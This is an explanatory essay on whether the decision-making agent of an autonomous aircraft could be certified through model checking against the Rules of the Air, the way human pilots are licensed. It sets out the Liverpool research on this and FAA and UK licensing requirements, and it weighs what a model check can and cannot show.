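# Certifying an autonomous aircraft's decision-making agent the way human pilots are licensed

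## Why does taking the pilot out leave a gap in aircraft certification?

Aviation regulators approve aircraft and pilots separately. In airworthiness certification, they approve an aircraft's design on evidence that it meets set safety requirements. In pilot licensing, they approve a person to fly after training, examinations, a flight test and a medical check. Software that makes a pilot's decisions does not fit neatly into either procedure, because it is part of the aircraft but does work for which a person would need a licence. From 2011, a group of computer scientists and engineers at the University of Liverpool developed a proposal to hold such software to the rules and judgments that regulators expect of a licensed pilot, and to replace the examination with model checking, which automatically searches everything a program can do for breaches of a stated requirement.

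Automation carries out a set task under a pilot's direction, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. In remote piloting, a person on the ground is in charge and steers or monitors the aircraft, and can change its course at any time. Autonomy means the software itself chooses how to reach the goals people have given it.

Lawyers define autonomy more narrowly than some certification researchers do. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposes in its consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024) that an aircraft is autonomous only if it has no human pilot, or has one who cannot intervene in the normal course of the flight. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues call any system autonomous if it decides how to pursue delegated goals. They also assume that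 a remote pilot can take control at any point, so the Law Commission would probably class their aircraft as remotely piloted.

### Certifying the aircraft, licensing the pilot

A British manufacturer of a new aircraft must first win approval as a design organisation. It then sends the Civil Aviation Authority, the national regulator, a proposed certification programme that identifies the requirements the design has to meet. The specification CS-25 sets these requirements for large aeroplanes, and CS-23 sets them for aeroplanes with no more than 19 passenger seats and a take-off mass of up to 8,618 kg. The Authority witnesses tests or reviews the manufacturer's records and, if the evidence satisfies it, issues a type certificate for the design. The Law Commission explains that each individual aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which is subject to a yearly review.

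Part of the evidence concerns how often equipment fails and what happens when it does. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) gives the limits designers work within: less than one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, one major failure per 100,000, one hazardous failure per 10 million and one catastrophic failure per billion.

The manufacturer does not have to show that the pilot is competent. In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, a 2011 paper on unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), Cameron, Webster and colleagues point out that certification assumes a suitably qualified crew. The regulator justifies that assumption by examining and licensing each pilot, and international rules make one crew member, the pilot in command, responsible for conducting the flight safely. Patchett and colleagues describe the two sides of aviation safety with an industry phrase,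 "Safe to Fly – Flown Safely". An aircraft is safe to fly if its design meets the certification requirements. Flying it safely depends on procedures and operations, which have so far relied on the crew.

### What changes when software decides

The parts an autonomous aircraft shares with a piloted one can be certified under the existing rules, but Webster and colleagues observe that every function those rules assume the pilot will perform now needs certification too. For example, the operating rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, so manufacturers have not had to prove that the aircraft could do this alone. With nobody on board, avoiding traffic becomes a function of the product, and the manufacturer has to supply evidence that the aircraft can do it.

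The usual safety assessment methods help little here. Engineers take each function of a system and ask whether the system might perform it when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it wrongly. Those questions suit a fuel pump, because the engineer knows beforehand when the pump should run. They are much harder to apply to a decision such as whether to divert around bad weather, where the right answer depends on the situation. Patchett and colleagues note that such an analysis reveals little about the decisions that software takes over from the pilot, because nobody certifies those decisions in a piloted aircraft.

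A remote pilot only partly closes the gap. They lack the sights, sounds and motion that a pilot on board uses to tell what is happening, and they depend on a data link that can drop out. When the link fails, the aircraft becomes fully autonomous, even if only for a few seconds, and an onboard system must keep making safe decisions. Webster and colleagues conclude that even a remotely piloted aircraft is likely to carry decision-making software that needs certification.

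Rules for that software have been slow to appear, partly because manufacturers want settled requirements before they invest in a design, while regulators want an actual aircraft to examine before they write the requirements. British law requires an uncrewed aircraft designed to carry people to have a certified design, but in February 2024 the Law Commission found that no specifications existed for certifying one. The final report of the Commission's *Aviation autonomy* review, published on 20 May 2026, recommends that the law reallocate the pilot's responsibilities in fully autonomous operations, and leaves the decision to the government.

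### The British guidance of 2010

In place of regulations, the Liverpool group worked from guidance. Its source was CAP 722, the Civil Aviation Authority's document on unmanned aircraft in British airspace, in the edition of April 2010. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the paper of 2011 that set out the proposal, quote its governing principle: unmanned aircraft must meet "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft". The Liverpool papers draw three tests from the guidance:

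- **Safety.** The unmanned aircraft must be no less safe than a manned one.
- **Equivalence.** It must be equivalent to a manned aircraft in its behaviour.
- **Transparency.** Other airspace users and air traffic control must be able to deal with it without special or additional services.

The papers word the test of equivalence differently. In 2011, Cameron and colleagues describe it as the ability to comply with existing aviation rules and regulations. The 2014 paper's wording, "equivalent to manned aircraft in its behaviour", is more demanding, because pilots do a good deal that no rule prescribes. The group calls its goal human equivalence, meaning that the unmanned aircraft should be as safe as a piloted one and behave like one.

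The Authority revises its guidance often, so the date matters. The publication history in the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 722* (2020) dates the fourth edition to 6 April 2010 and the fifth to 10 August 2012, so a newer edition was already out when the 2014 paper cited the fourth. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 722* (2024) is version 9.2. Webster and colleagues stress that the three tests were guidelines and that the regulations had still to be developed, so the tests were not law even in 2010.

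### The agent above the flight control system

The proposal assumes that engineers can separate a pilot's decisions from the handling of the aircraft and put them in different pieces of software. The agent, called the Executive in the Liverpool studies, makes high-level choices such as when to taxi, which route to take and whether to avoid another aircraft. The flight control system below it turns those choices into movements of the controls and engines, much as an autopilot does. A third program, the Planner, calculates routes so that the Executive does not have to.

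Cameron and colleagues show the arrangement on a simulated flight by a light aircraft, call sign VEC123, from Aberporth in west Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland. While the aircraft waits on the ground, the Executive sends the destination to the Planner. The Planner finds the shortest path through its map of UK navigation points and returns a list of coordinates. The Executive can accept or reject this plan. For example, it can choose a slower route that keeps clear of other traffic over a quick one that passes too close. It sends the accepted route to the flight control system, which compares the aircraft's heading with the direction of the next point and rolls the aircraft to remove the difference, aiming for a turn rate of three degrees a second.

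VEC123 is cruising almost due north when another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height. When the distance between them falls below 20,000 feet (about six kilometres), the flight control system notifies the Executive. The Executive decides that the aircraft must take evasive action and changes the phase of flight from cruise to avoidance. The flight control system then receives a new heading to the right, in keeping with the Rules of the Air, the legal rules on matters such as who gives way and when a pilot needs clearance. After the other aircraft has passed, the Executive changes the phase back to cruise and VEC123 continues to its next point. The simulation supplied exact positions for both aircraft, which real sensors would not.

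Throughout the flight, the Executive chooses between courses of action and leaves calculations such as the angle of roll to the flight control system. This division of work makes the Executive comparable to a pilot. The airframe and the automatic controls can follow the established route to certification, and the Executive is the only program that raises the new question of whether its decisions are sound.

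### Beliefs, goals and plans

The Liverpool group wrote the Executive as a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it is trying to achieve, and intentions are what it has decided to do. Webster and colleagues say that the terms are a metaphor and that the program has no beliefs or desires in the full human sense. A belief is an entry in a store of facts, which the program updates from its sensors. If a sensor reports an aircraft 541.2 feet away at 161.3 knots, the agent may store those figures, round them, or record only whether the separation is safe.

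Gwendolen, the programming language of the Liverpool agents, expresses behaviour as a set of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition called a guard, and a list of deeds. One plan from the agent of 2011 reads as follows in ordinary words:

When the agent takes on the goal of dealing with an approaching object, and if it believes it is in normal flight with a certain direction, it deletes the belief that flight is normal, changes its direction to "right", records that it is in emergency avoidance with an object approaching, and requests new sensor data.

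The Law Commission counts the lack of predictability and explainability among the main reasons artificial intelligence is hard to certify. The Liverpool proposal avoids that difficulty for the agent by having people write its plans. An engineer who wants to know why the aircraft turned can find the plan that ran and the beliefs and goals that triggered it, which is seldom possible with software that learned its behaviour from data.

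### Model checking

Testing covers some of the ways a program might run. A model checker takes a description of the program and its surroundings, and checks every run that the description allows against a requirement written in logic. As a simple example, suppose that an agent handles only the first few minutes of a flight and can be in four states.

| State | Believes it has clearance to taxi? | Believes it is taxiing? | Possible next states |
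|---|---|---|---|
| A. Waiting, no answer from the controller | No | No | A or B |
| B. Waiting, clearance received | Yes | No | C |
| C. Taxiing | Yes | Yes | D |
| D. Holding at the runway | Yes | No | D |

The model checker starts in A and follows every possible step. It records the states it has visited, so it can finish after four states even though the agent might stay in A or D for ever.

The requirement that the agent must not taxi without permission becomes a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time:

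□(B taxiing → B clearance)

The box means "always", that is, now and at every later moment of the run, and B means "the agent believes". The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. The agent believes it is taxiing only in state C, where it also believes it has clearance, so the requirement holds. If a programmer left the guard off one plan, the agent could begin to taxi straight from A. That would create a fifth state, taxiing without clearance. The model checker would reach that state, find the formula false and report the run that led there.

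The position of the box matters. Without the brackets, B taxiing → □ B clearance would mean that if the agent believes it is taxiing at the start of the run, it must believe it has clearance from then on. In this toy system the agent never starts out believing it is taxiing, so the formula would be true even of the faulty program.

The diamond in ◇(B taxiing) means "eventually", either now or at some later moment, so the formula requires the agent to believe at some point that it is taxiing. The run A, B, C, D satisfies this. The run in which the controller never answers and the agent stays in A does not, so the model checker reports a failure. Tests in which the controller always replied would have missed it. The engineer has to judge whether the failure is a fault, and here it is not, because an aircraft without clearance should wait. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an event an hour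 later satisfies the formula as well as one a second later.

"The agent believes" something means only that it is in the agent's store of facts. If a faulty radio message adds a clearance that no controller gave, the formula "the agent believes it has clearance" is still true.

Real agents have far more than four states. Ten independent yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Computer scientists call this growth the state space explosion, and it is the main limit on the method. The Executive queries its sensors and other subsystems one at a time, partly to keep the number of states down. The group's main tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the search on the agent program itself, so engineers don't have to build a separate model of the agent. But Webster and colleagues reported in 2011 that checking a single rule this way took minutes or hours,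 compared with milliseconds for a simpler model of the same agent in another tool.

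## What does a pilot's licence show about the person who holds it?

The Liverpool proposal is modelled on the licensing of human pilots, so its strength depends partly on what a licence proves. The private pilot certificate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is a useful example because the FAA publishes its requirements in detail. In general, the holder may carry passengers but may not fly for pay. The FAA's *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* (2023) says the process aims to ensure that the applicant has the knowledge, skill and risk management ability that a pilot in command needs.

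### Before the flight test

An applicant for an aeroplane certificate must be at least 17 and able to read, speak, write and understand English. They must also hold at least a third-class medical certificate, the least demanding of three classes, or qualify under BasicMed, a simpler scheme for certain flights. The third-class standard requires distant vision of 20/40 or better in each eye, with glasses if necessary. Epilepsy or psychosis normally rules an applicant out. A third-class medical certificate lasts five years for people under 40 and two years for everyone else.

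US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, also set a minimum flying time. Under the *Aeronautical experience* section, as of July 2026, an applicant for a single-engine aeroplane rating must log at least 40 hours, including 20 with an instructor and 10 solo. The instruction must include three hours each of cross-country flying, night flying, flying by instruments alone, and preparation for the test. One solo flight must cover 150 nautical miles (about 280 km), with landings at three points. Simulators can normally replace only 2.5 hours of the training.

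Other countries' requirements are similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for licences worldwide, also normally requires at least 40 hours. The European Union requires 45, including 25 under instruction and 10 solo.

The written examination has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70 per cent, so an applicant can pass with 18 wrong answers. According to the FAA's *Airman Certification Standards Companion Guide for Pilots* (2023), the test centre prints a code for each question the applicant missed, and the examiner asks about those subjects in the oral part of the practical test.

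### One task, thirteen elements

The practical test combines an oral examination with a flight. The examiner is usually an experienced pilot whom the FAA has authorised to give the test. The FAA's final rule *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024) made the standards the examiner follows binding by adding them to the regulations.

Eleven areas of operation, from preflight preparation to parking, apply to a single-engine land aeroplane. Each area contains tasks, and each task has separate elements for knowledge, risk management and skill. One example of a task is diversion, in which the pilot abandons the planned destination for another.

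| Part of the task | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | How to select an alternate destination; which situations require a departure from the flight plan or from a controller's instructions |
| Risk management | How to deal with collision hazards and distraction; when a diversion would be prudent; how to choose an airport; how to use automation, controllers and other help |
| Skill | Select a suitable destination and route; estimate heading, groundspeed, arrival time and fuel; hold altitude within 200 feet and heading within 15 degrees; update the weather in flight; use the displays; turn promptly towards the destination |

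Only one of the task's thirteen elements, on altitude and heading, has a numerical limit. The others use words such as "suitable", "reasonable" and "promptly", which the examiner has to interpret. Two applicants might choose different airports and both pass, but one of them might have failed for the same choice in a strong crosswind.

The FAA says risk management involves noticing a hazard, weighing how likely and how severe its consequences are, and acting to reduce the risk. Earlier editions often worded the risk management elements as failures, such as "Failure to use the proper checklist" in the task on equipment malfunctions. The FAA found that such wording mostly repeated the skill elements and left examiners little room to explore what the applicant understood. The current edition lists "Checklist usage" instead and adds the startle response, a person's first reaction to a sudden fault.

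### What the examiner observes

The handling tasks have more numerical limits. The table lists some of the limits for the private certificate and those for the steep turn in the commercial pilot test, as reproduced in the CFI Notebook's *Commercial Pilot Airplane Steep Turns Lesson Plan*.

| Manoeuvre | Altitude | Heading | Airspeed | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | ±100 ft | ±10° | +10/−0 knots | ±10° |
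| Straight and level on instruments | ±200 ft | ±20° | ±10 knots | No figure |
| Steep turn at about 50° of bank (commercial) | ±100 ft | ±10° on rolling out | ±10 knots | ±5° |

Examiners use judgment as well as instrument readings to grade manoeuvres. In slow flight, the applicant flies just fast enough to avoid setting off the stall warning, which sounds when the wing is close to losing lift. The FAA does not fail an applicant who notices and corrects a momentary warning caused by turbulence. An applicant fails for deviating continually, or for not noticing or correcting the error. For recovery from an approach to a stall, the FAA tells examiners not to set a fixed limit on the height lost, because too many circumstances affect it.

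Examiners also choose much of the test. SAFE's *Using the ACS for Scenario-Based Evaluation*, a guide from an association of flight instructors, explains that examiners must test every skill element of a task but only one element of knowledge and one of risk management. They must therefore test at least eight of the thirteen elements in the diversion task. The weather task in the FAA's *Private Pilot Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024), a reprint of the same standards, lists twelve conditions, including fog, icing and thunderstorms. An examiner who picks that topic must cover at least three of them.

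The FAA expects examiners to build scenarios that combine tasks, such as making a decision about weather and calculating the aircraft's performance. It also advises them to introduce realistic distractions during the flight, because many accidents have followed a distraction at a critical moment. An applicant who neglects sound decision-making fails the task, even if the aircraft stays within its limits.

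If the result of a task is uncertain, the examiner must have the applicant repeat all or part of it. The CFI Notebook's *Flight Instructor Lesson Plans* notes that this does not allow applicants to practise a task they have already failed. An applicant who fails receives a notice of disapproval and can return after more training. If bad weather or a mechanical fault stops the test, the examiner can issue a letter of discontinuance, and the applicant finishes on another day.

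### From a short test to general competence

The flight part of the test often lasts about an hour and a half. Suppose a pilot makes dangerous mistakes at random moments, once every 50 flight hours on average. The chance that this pilot completes the test flight without one is e^(−1.5/50), or about 97 per cent, so a very unsafe pilot would nearly always look safe. Even over 40 hours of training, the chance of making no dangerous mistake is about 45 per cent.

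The test is more informative than a random sample of flying because the examiner fills it with hard moments, but it leaves out the worst ones. The FAA instructs examiners to have the applicant simulate any part of a manoeuvre that would endanger the flight, and not to simulate an engine failure in a single-engine aeroplane unless a safe landing is possible. The task on spins has no skill elements, so the applicant has to explain how to recover from a spin but not demonstrate it.

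The examiner therefore relies on a good deal that the test does not measure. Some of it comes from the instructor, who has watched the applicant for many hours and decided when they could safely fly alone. The rest comes from what people can assume about one another:

- **Ordinary perception.** The medical examination checks the applicant's eyes. It does not check whether they can tell a lake from a car park, or see that cattle on a runway are a reason not to land. The standards also expect an applicant to recognise an approaching stall by "sight, sound, or feel", which presumes a body that senses motion.
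- **Common sense.** An applicant who diverts sensibly around a thunderstorm in the test will probably also avoid a column of smoke, although no one has taught them a rule about smoke. The examiner can sample a few situations because people carry what they understand from one to the next.
- **Fear of death.** A pilot on board shares the danger with the passengers, and so has a reason for care that no regulator needs to supply. This assumption is shakier than it looks, since pilots do fly into weather that kills them. The FAA's teaching material names a feeling of invulnerability as one of the hazardous attitudes that pilots must learn to resist.
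- **The ability to learn.** Pilots often call the private certificate a licence to learn. A new holder has little experience, and the system expects them to improve with practice and to remember a bad fright.
- **Personal accountability.** A pilot can lose the certificate, a career or their liberty through misconduct.

These assumptions make it reasonable to treat a good performance on a few tasks as evidence about thousands of untested situations. They come from long experience with people, and an engineer cannot take them for granted in software.

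### Ratings, limits and later checks

A licence covers only certain kinds of flying. A rating states which aircraft or conditions the holder has qualified for, and the eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 61* lists the test standard for each certificate and rating. When a pilot adds a rating, the FAA decides which abilities carry over. A single-engine pilot adding a rating for multi-engine land aeroplanes must repeat all the tasks on stalls and slow flight and show that they can handle the aircraft with one engine stopped, but does not have to repeat the tasks on navigation or night flying. A helicopter pilot seeking the same rating is also excused the navigation tasks, but a balloonist must take all the navigation tasks.

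Some certificates carry a restriction because of the aircraft used in the test. On many twin-engine aeroplanes, if one engine fails, the thrust of the other swings the aircraft off course, and below a published minimum speed the pilot cannot hold it straight. An applicant who takes the test in an aircraft without such a published speed normally receives a certificate marked "Limited to Center Thrust". To remove the limit, they must handle engine failures in an aircraft that has a published minimum speed.

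The FAA can also make rules for individual models. The eCFR's *Part 61*, the main American regulation on pilot certification, opens with special training and experience requirements for two light helicopters, the Robinson R-22 and R-44. These requirements apply to anyone who wants to handle the controls, so a general helicopter rating is not enough to fly either model.

An American pilot certificate does not expire, but its holder must meet recurring requirements to keep using it. To act as pilot in command, they must have completed a flight review in the previous 24 calendar months, with at least an hour each of flight and ground instruction. To carry passengers, they must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Airline pilots face more frequent checks, mostly in simulators. Meeting these minimums does not prove that someone flies well, and the FAA lists "Proficiency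 versus currency" among the risks an applicant must be able to discuss.

The FAA can re-examine a pilot at any time. It can also suspend or revoke a certificate when safety requires it, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The decision to license someone needs to be open to correction in this way because the examiner saw so little of the pilot.

Competency-based training is meant to give assessors a larger sample of a pilot's performance. In 2006, ICAO introduced the multi-crew pilot licence for airline co-pilots. Trainees still need at least 240 hours, much of which they can spend in simulators, but instructors assess them against defined competencies throughout the course. Some airlines now run their recurrent training in a similar way. Instructors watch how a crew communicates, shares out work and solves problems in varied scenarios, whereas crews in older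 programmes repeated a fixed set of manoeuvres. Assessors still have to use their judgement, but they can base it on more observations, made under more varied conditions.

### Do the requirements fit the flying?

Current requirements may also test abilities that pilots no longer use. *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026) examines this for aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. The FAA paid for the study but has not adopted its conclusions as policy.

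Three people with no flying experience flew a simulated route more safely and more precisely than three licensed pilots did. The route included an instrument approach and several equipment failures. The pilots held instrument ratings but had never flown a remotely piloted or powered-lift aircraft. They used a modern cockpit display with controls like those of the F-35B fighter. The novices used EZ-Fly, a system in which the operator commands the aircraft's path and the computer works out the pitch and roll needed to follow it. EZ-Fly also handled equipment failures automatically.

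This does not show that training is useless, because the two groups differed in equipment as well as experience. The study did not include pilots using EZ-Fly or novices using the other system. Each group also had just three people, so one unusually good or bad performance could change the result a great deal.

All three pilots failed to calculate weight and balance correctly by hand. This calculation shows whether the aircraft will be stable with its load. Martos and Duerksen regard the requirement to do it by hand as obsolete, since pilots now use software. The failures also suggest that a skill that applicants must show to qualify can fade afterwards without anyone noticing.

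Martos and Duerksen propose a new licence category based on how the pilot controls the aircraft, unlike existing categories, which are based on how it produces lift. For remote pilots, they would remove steep turns and replace the spin and stall requirements with training on loss of control in general. They would still require basic flying experience on board a real aircraft, because they consider simulators and remote flying insufficient for a beginner. They also recommend that the FAA revise pilot licensing and aircraft certification together. When a computer prevents stalls, some of what the pilot had to demonstrate becomes something the manufacturer must prove.

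### The commander's trust

Military instructors measure flying much as civilian examiners do. A training instruction from the US Navy's air training command (CNATRA, 2004) requires a student in a steep turn to hold altitude within 100 feet, airspeed within 10 knots and bank within 5 degrees, and to roll out within 5 degrees of the intended heading. The FAA allows applicants for a commercial licence 10 degrees on the rollout heading.

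The Navy qualifies pilots on more than those scores. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes qualifying a naval pilot as "largely a trust process", whereas officials clear the aircraft through an engineering process that reduces risk. A commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified is trusting that person's decisions in abnormal conditions, including ones that no instructor foresaw. A civilian examiner may first meet an applicant on the day of the test, and has to place much the same trust in them after a few hours.

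## What is the argument for examining the agent as a pilot is examined?

Software can give an examiner more evidence than a few hours with a pilot can, because engineers can write down the software's decision rules before the flight and search through their consequences. The Liverpool group based its argument on that possibility.

Webster and colleagues gave the core of the argument in 2011 in one paragraph, which mentions the pilot's licence only in a parenthesis. With its steps separated and its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

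1. Airframes and automatic flight control systems already have an established route to certification.
2. The main difference that remains between an unmanned aircraft and a piloted one, and possibly the only difference, is the software that makes the decisions.
3. To earn a licence, a pilot must be able to make the decisions a pilot should make, and these should follow the Rules of the Air.
4. The agent's decisions are explicit in its program.
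5. A model checker can examine every decision the program allows and compare it with the rules.
6. So a successful check gives the regulator evidence about the agent of the kind that a licence gives about a pilot.

The argument relies heavily on the Rules of the Air. The regulator wants to know whether the agent decides as a good pilot should, but Webster and colleagues concede that human behaviour is very difficult to analyse in general. They use the rules as a substitute because every pilot is supposed to follow them and engineers can translate at least some of them into logic.

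Checking whether an agent follows the rules works better for finding bad agents than for recognising good ones. An agent that breaks the rules for no reason is not deciding like a good pilot, but a poor agent may still follow them all. For example, an aircraft that never left its parking place would comply with all three rules used in the 2011 study: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission.

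### A licence or a piece of evidence?

The strong reading of the conclusion is that passing the check amounts to a licence, so the agent may do whatever a licensed pilot may do. A weaker reading treats a pass as one part of the larger case that the manufacturer makes to the regulator.

Webster and colleagues make only the weak version of the argument. They write that showing conformity to the rules "is not the same as providing sufficient evidence for certification", and call it "one piece of evidence". *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier version of the paper by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, lacks this caveat and states that a match with a human pilot's decisions "would provide powerful evidence" to a regulator, where the later version has "could".

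A few passages in the later version still support the strong reading. In the conclusions, Webster and colleagues suggest that formal methods could help to show that an aircraft poses no more risk than a manned one, which is far more than three rules can support. They also say that they establish that an autonomous system is "equivalent" to a human pilot, but they keep the quotation marks and add "even to a limited extent". Patchett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2011 paper, are more cautious. They think it unlikely that an unmanned aircraft will ever be certified on evidence generated virtually, although such evidence can be used to focus flight tests on the riskiest conditions.

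The weak reading suits the way certification works. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes certification as a negotiation in which the applicant offers evidence to persuade an authority that it has explored and dealt with the relevant safety requirements. In 2014, Webster and colleagues listed three pieces of such evidence: the results of model checking, further checks with a more detailed environment model, and comparisons with flight simulation. They had hoped in 2011 that model checking would replace some of manufacturers' testing, though this would require more expert analysts. Regulators had still not settled the matter in 2020, when *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues) proposed a roadmap towards guidelines for regulators.

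A model check and a pilot's licensing examination cover different things, so even the modest claim that a model check gives evidence "of the kind" a licence gives needs some qualification.

| | Practical test of a pilot | Model check of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A person flying an aircraft | A program running in an environment model |
| Coverage | A few tasks, judged for knowledge, risk management and skill | Every run the model allows, judged only against the stated properties |
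| Assumptions | The person's perception, common sense and ability to learn extend to untested situations | The model includes every input that matters, the formulas capture the rules, and the rest of the aircraft works |
| Result | Permission to fly, which the regulator can withdraw | A finding that a property holds, or a run that breaks it |

Unlike the practical test, a model check gives no evidence of how the agent would behave in untested situations. If the model contains no smoke, for example, passing the check gives no reason to expect the agent to steer around smoke.

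### What the agent chooses, and why

The 2011 argument concerns whether the agent's choices follow the rules. Fisher, Dennis and Webster extend it to the agent's reasons. They observe that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but often need to know why a program that makes its own decisions chose one course over another.

They propose to verify that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad situation. They express this requirement in logic:

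B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

Here φ is something the agent might do, I means "the agent intends" and ¬ means "not". If the agent believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

The argument for verifying the agent's choices, and leaving the outcomes to other methods, has two parts. The first is practical, since nobody can model the world precisely enough to say for certain what an action will cause. The second is that people judge each other in a similar way. We generally accept that someone has behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible.

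Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a person under the rubble, the robot leaves a survivor behind, but they still consider its decision correct because it was the best one available given the information it had.

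The distinction matters when engineers have to correct a fault. Suppose an aircraft lands on an occupied runway. If the agent believed the runway was clear, the engineers should look for the source of the false belief, perhaps in a sensor. If it believed the runway was occupied and landed anyway, the fault is in its plans. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call the agent "innocent" if its beliefs were merely inaccurate.

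They also argue that engineers can examine an agent more deeply than safety assessments examine a pilot. An assessment of a piloted aircraft usually assumes that the pilot, given the right information and capabilities, will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use a model checker to inspect an agent's intentions, which they cannot do with a pilot's. This is an advantage, although licensing has already supplied some evidence about the pilot.

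The requirement never to choose a known danger is weaker than the standard we apply to people. An agent with few beliefs can meet it easily. If nothing in the program represents ice on the wings, the agent can never knowingly take off with ice on them. A human pilot who took off without looking at the wings would be negligent even if unaware of the ice. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's description of a safe person includes competence and the use of available information, but the formula covers neither. The 2014 study partly fills this gap with a property that requires the agent to keep requesting new information from its air traffic control subsystem.

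The formula also fails to guide the agent when every option is bad. After an engine failure over a town, a pilot looks for the least dangerous place to land. If the agent believes that every possible landing will lead to something bad, the formula forbids it to intend any of them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognise this problem and want future properties to account for how likely and how serious each bad outcome is, so that the agent can compare its options.

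The aircraft checks they report do not fully cover the agent's reasons either. The three properties, one for each of the 2011 rules, mention only beliefs. One requires that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its direction is to the right. An agent that was turning right for an unrelated reason would satisfy this. An engineer can still find the reason by reading the plan that ran, but the model checker has not proved that the reason was good. Their satellite example comes closer because it includes an intention. If the satellite's agent believes it has left its path, it will eventually intend to return.

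### Is the agent the only difference?

The case for concentrating on the agent depends on the rest of the aircraft having a route to approval, and that route often presupposes a pilot. Rivera and Dietrich point out in an opinion essay, *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (2020), that autopilots have traditionally relied on the human crew to take control when they fail. Without a crew, either the agent must take over or the autopilot must be reliable enough to need no backup. The Liverpool agent could not take over, because it leaves the handling of the aircraft to the flight control system. Rivera and Dietrich favour systems that detect their own faults and switch to a simpler, more predictable way of flying.

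Some of the safety requirements would also need rewriting. Patchett and colleagues observe that the rule on equipment failures is mainly meant to keep passenger aircraft in the air or land them safely. An unmanned aircraft with no passengers might be designed to crash where it will hurt nobody, but the existing rule has no provision for treating this as a safe result.

Pilots also do more than make decisions:

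- They perceive. In the 2011 study, a sensor unit tells the agent that an object is approaching head-on, so the work of noticing and recognising the other aircraft is already done. A later version of the agent turns left if the other aircraft intends to turn left. A human pilot would infer this from the way its left wing drops, but in the study the sensor unit reports the intention as a fact. Part of the pilot's judgment has therefore moved into a component that the check takes for granted.
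- They negotiate. The simulated controller either grants clearance to taxi or refuses it. Real pilots also query instructions, explain why they cannot comply and suggest alternatives.
- They repair. A pilot may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and improvise. An agent can have plans for faults that its engineers foresaw, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster's satellite does for a broken fuel line.

Webster and colleagues partly allow for this. They count the systems directly associated with the agent as part of the difference between the two kinds of aircraft, and say the sensors, actuators and flight controls would need certification both separately and together. Some of the pilot's work may also pass to other people. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on trust in autonomous systems, says that an unclear division of authority between humans and machines complicates certification, and that human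 operators would still need some form of licence.

The agent is therefore not the only difference, but it may well be the one that existing procedures help with least. That is enough to support the weak reading, in which the check supplies one missing piece of evidence. The strong reading would hold only if the agent accounted for everything a licensed pilot contributes.

### Does the program contain all the decisions?

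Engineers can read the agent's reasons because people wrote its plans. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not consider agents that learn or make new plans, so the argument covers only one way of building the software.

According to Rivera and Dietrich, most developers of learning systems plan to freeze a version of the software, test it extensively and submit it for certification. Any later change would require a new certification, so the software could not improve in service the way a newly licensed pilot does. Freezing the software makes it stable enough to test, but does not make the reasons for its decisions readable.

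Even with a hand-written agent, engineers have to check the program that will fly. Webster and colleagues consider an aircraft whose existing agent is written in a language other than Gwendolen, such as SPARK Ada, which is used for safety-critical software. The engineers would have to build a Gwendolen model of that agent, and if the model were inaccurate, they would learn little about the real aircraft from checking it. Using the Gwendolen program itself as the agent avoids this problem.

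The claim that a model checker examines every decision is limited in a similar way, because the checker compares decisions only with the requirements somebody has written down for it. The edition of the Rules of the Air that the group used ran to about 15,000 words, and many of the rules involve ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. Checking every decision against three rules leaves most of the rulebook unexamined.

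### Which pilot sets the standard?

The earlier version of the 2011 paper requires the agent to make the same decisions as a human pilot "would make", and the later version makes an important change by replacing "would" with "should".

A standard based on what pilots would do requires evidence about real pilots, and they disagree. If 100 licensed pilots met the same worsening weather and 70 turned back while 30 continued, the agent would have no single human decision to match. It could copy the majority, but the majority is not always right. If it instead continued on 30 flights in every 100, as the group did, it would reproduce the pilots' mistakes along with their good decisions.

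A standard based on what pilots should do avoids copying their mistakes, but someone has to define the right decision. The Rules of the Air settle some cases, and the Liverpool group interviewed experts about others for its 2014 study. *Assured Autonomy* describes the wider problem as unsolved because it remains unclear how to establish the specifications against which an autonomous system would be certified.

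Rivera and Dietrich note that it is also hard to say how well the agent must perform, because human pilots' abilities vary widely. A licence sets a minimum. If every aircraft carried an agent no better than the weakest pilot who can pass the test, flying would become less safe, because most pilots are better than that. Such an agent would meet the standard for a licence but fail the British test of being no less safe than a manned aircraft.

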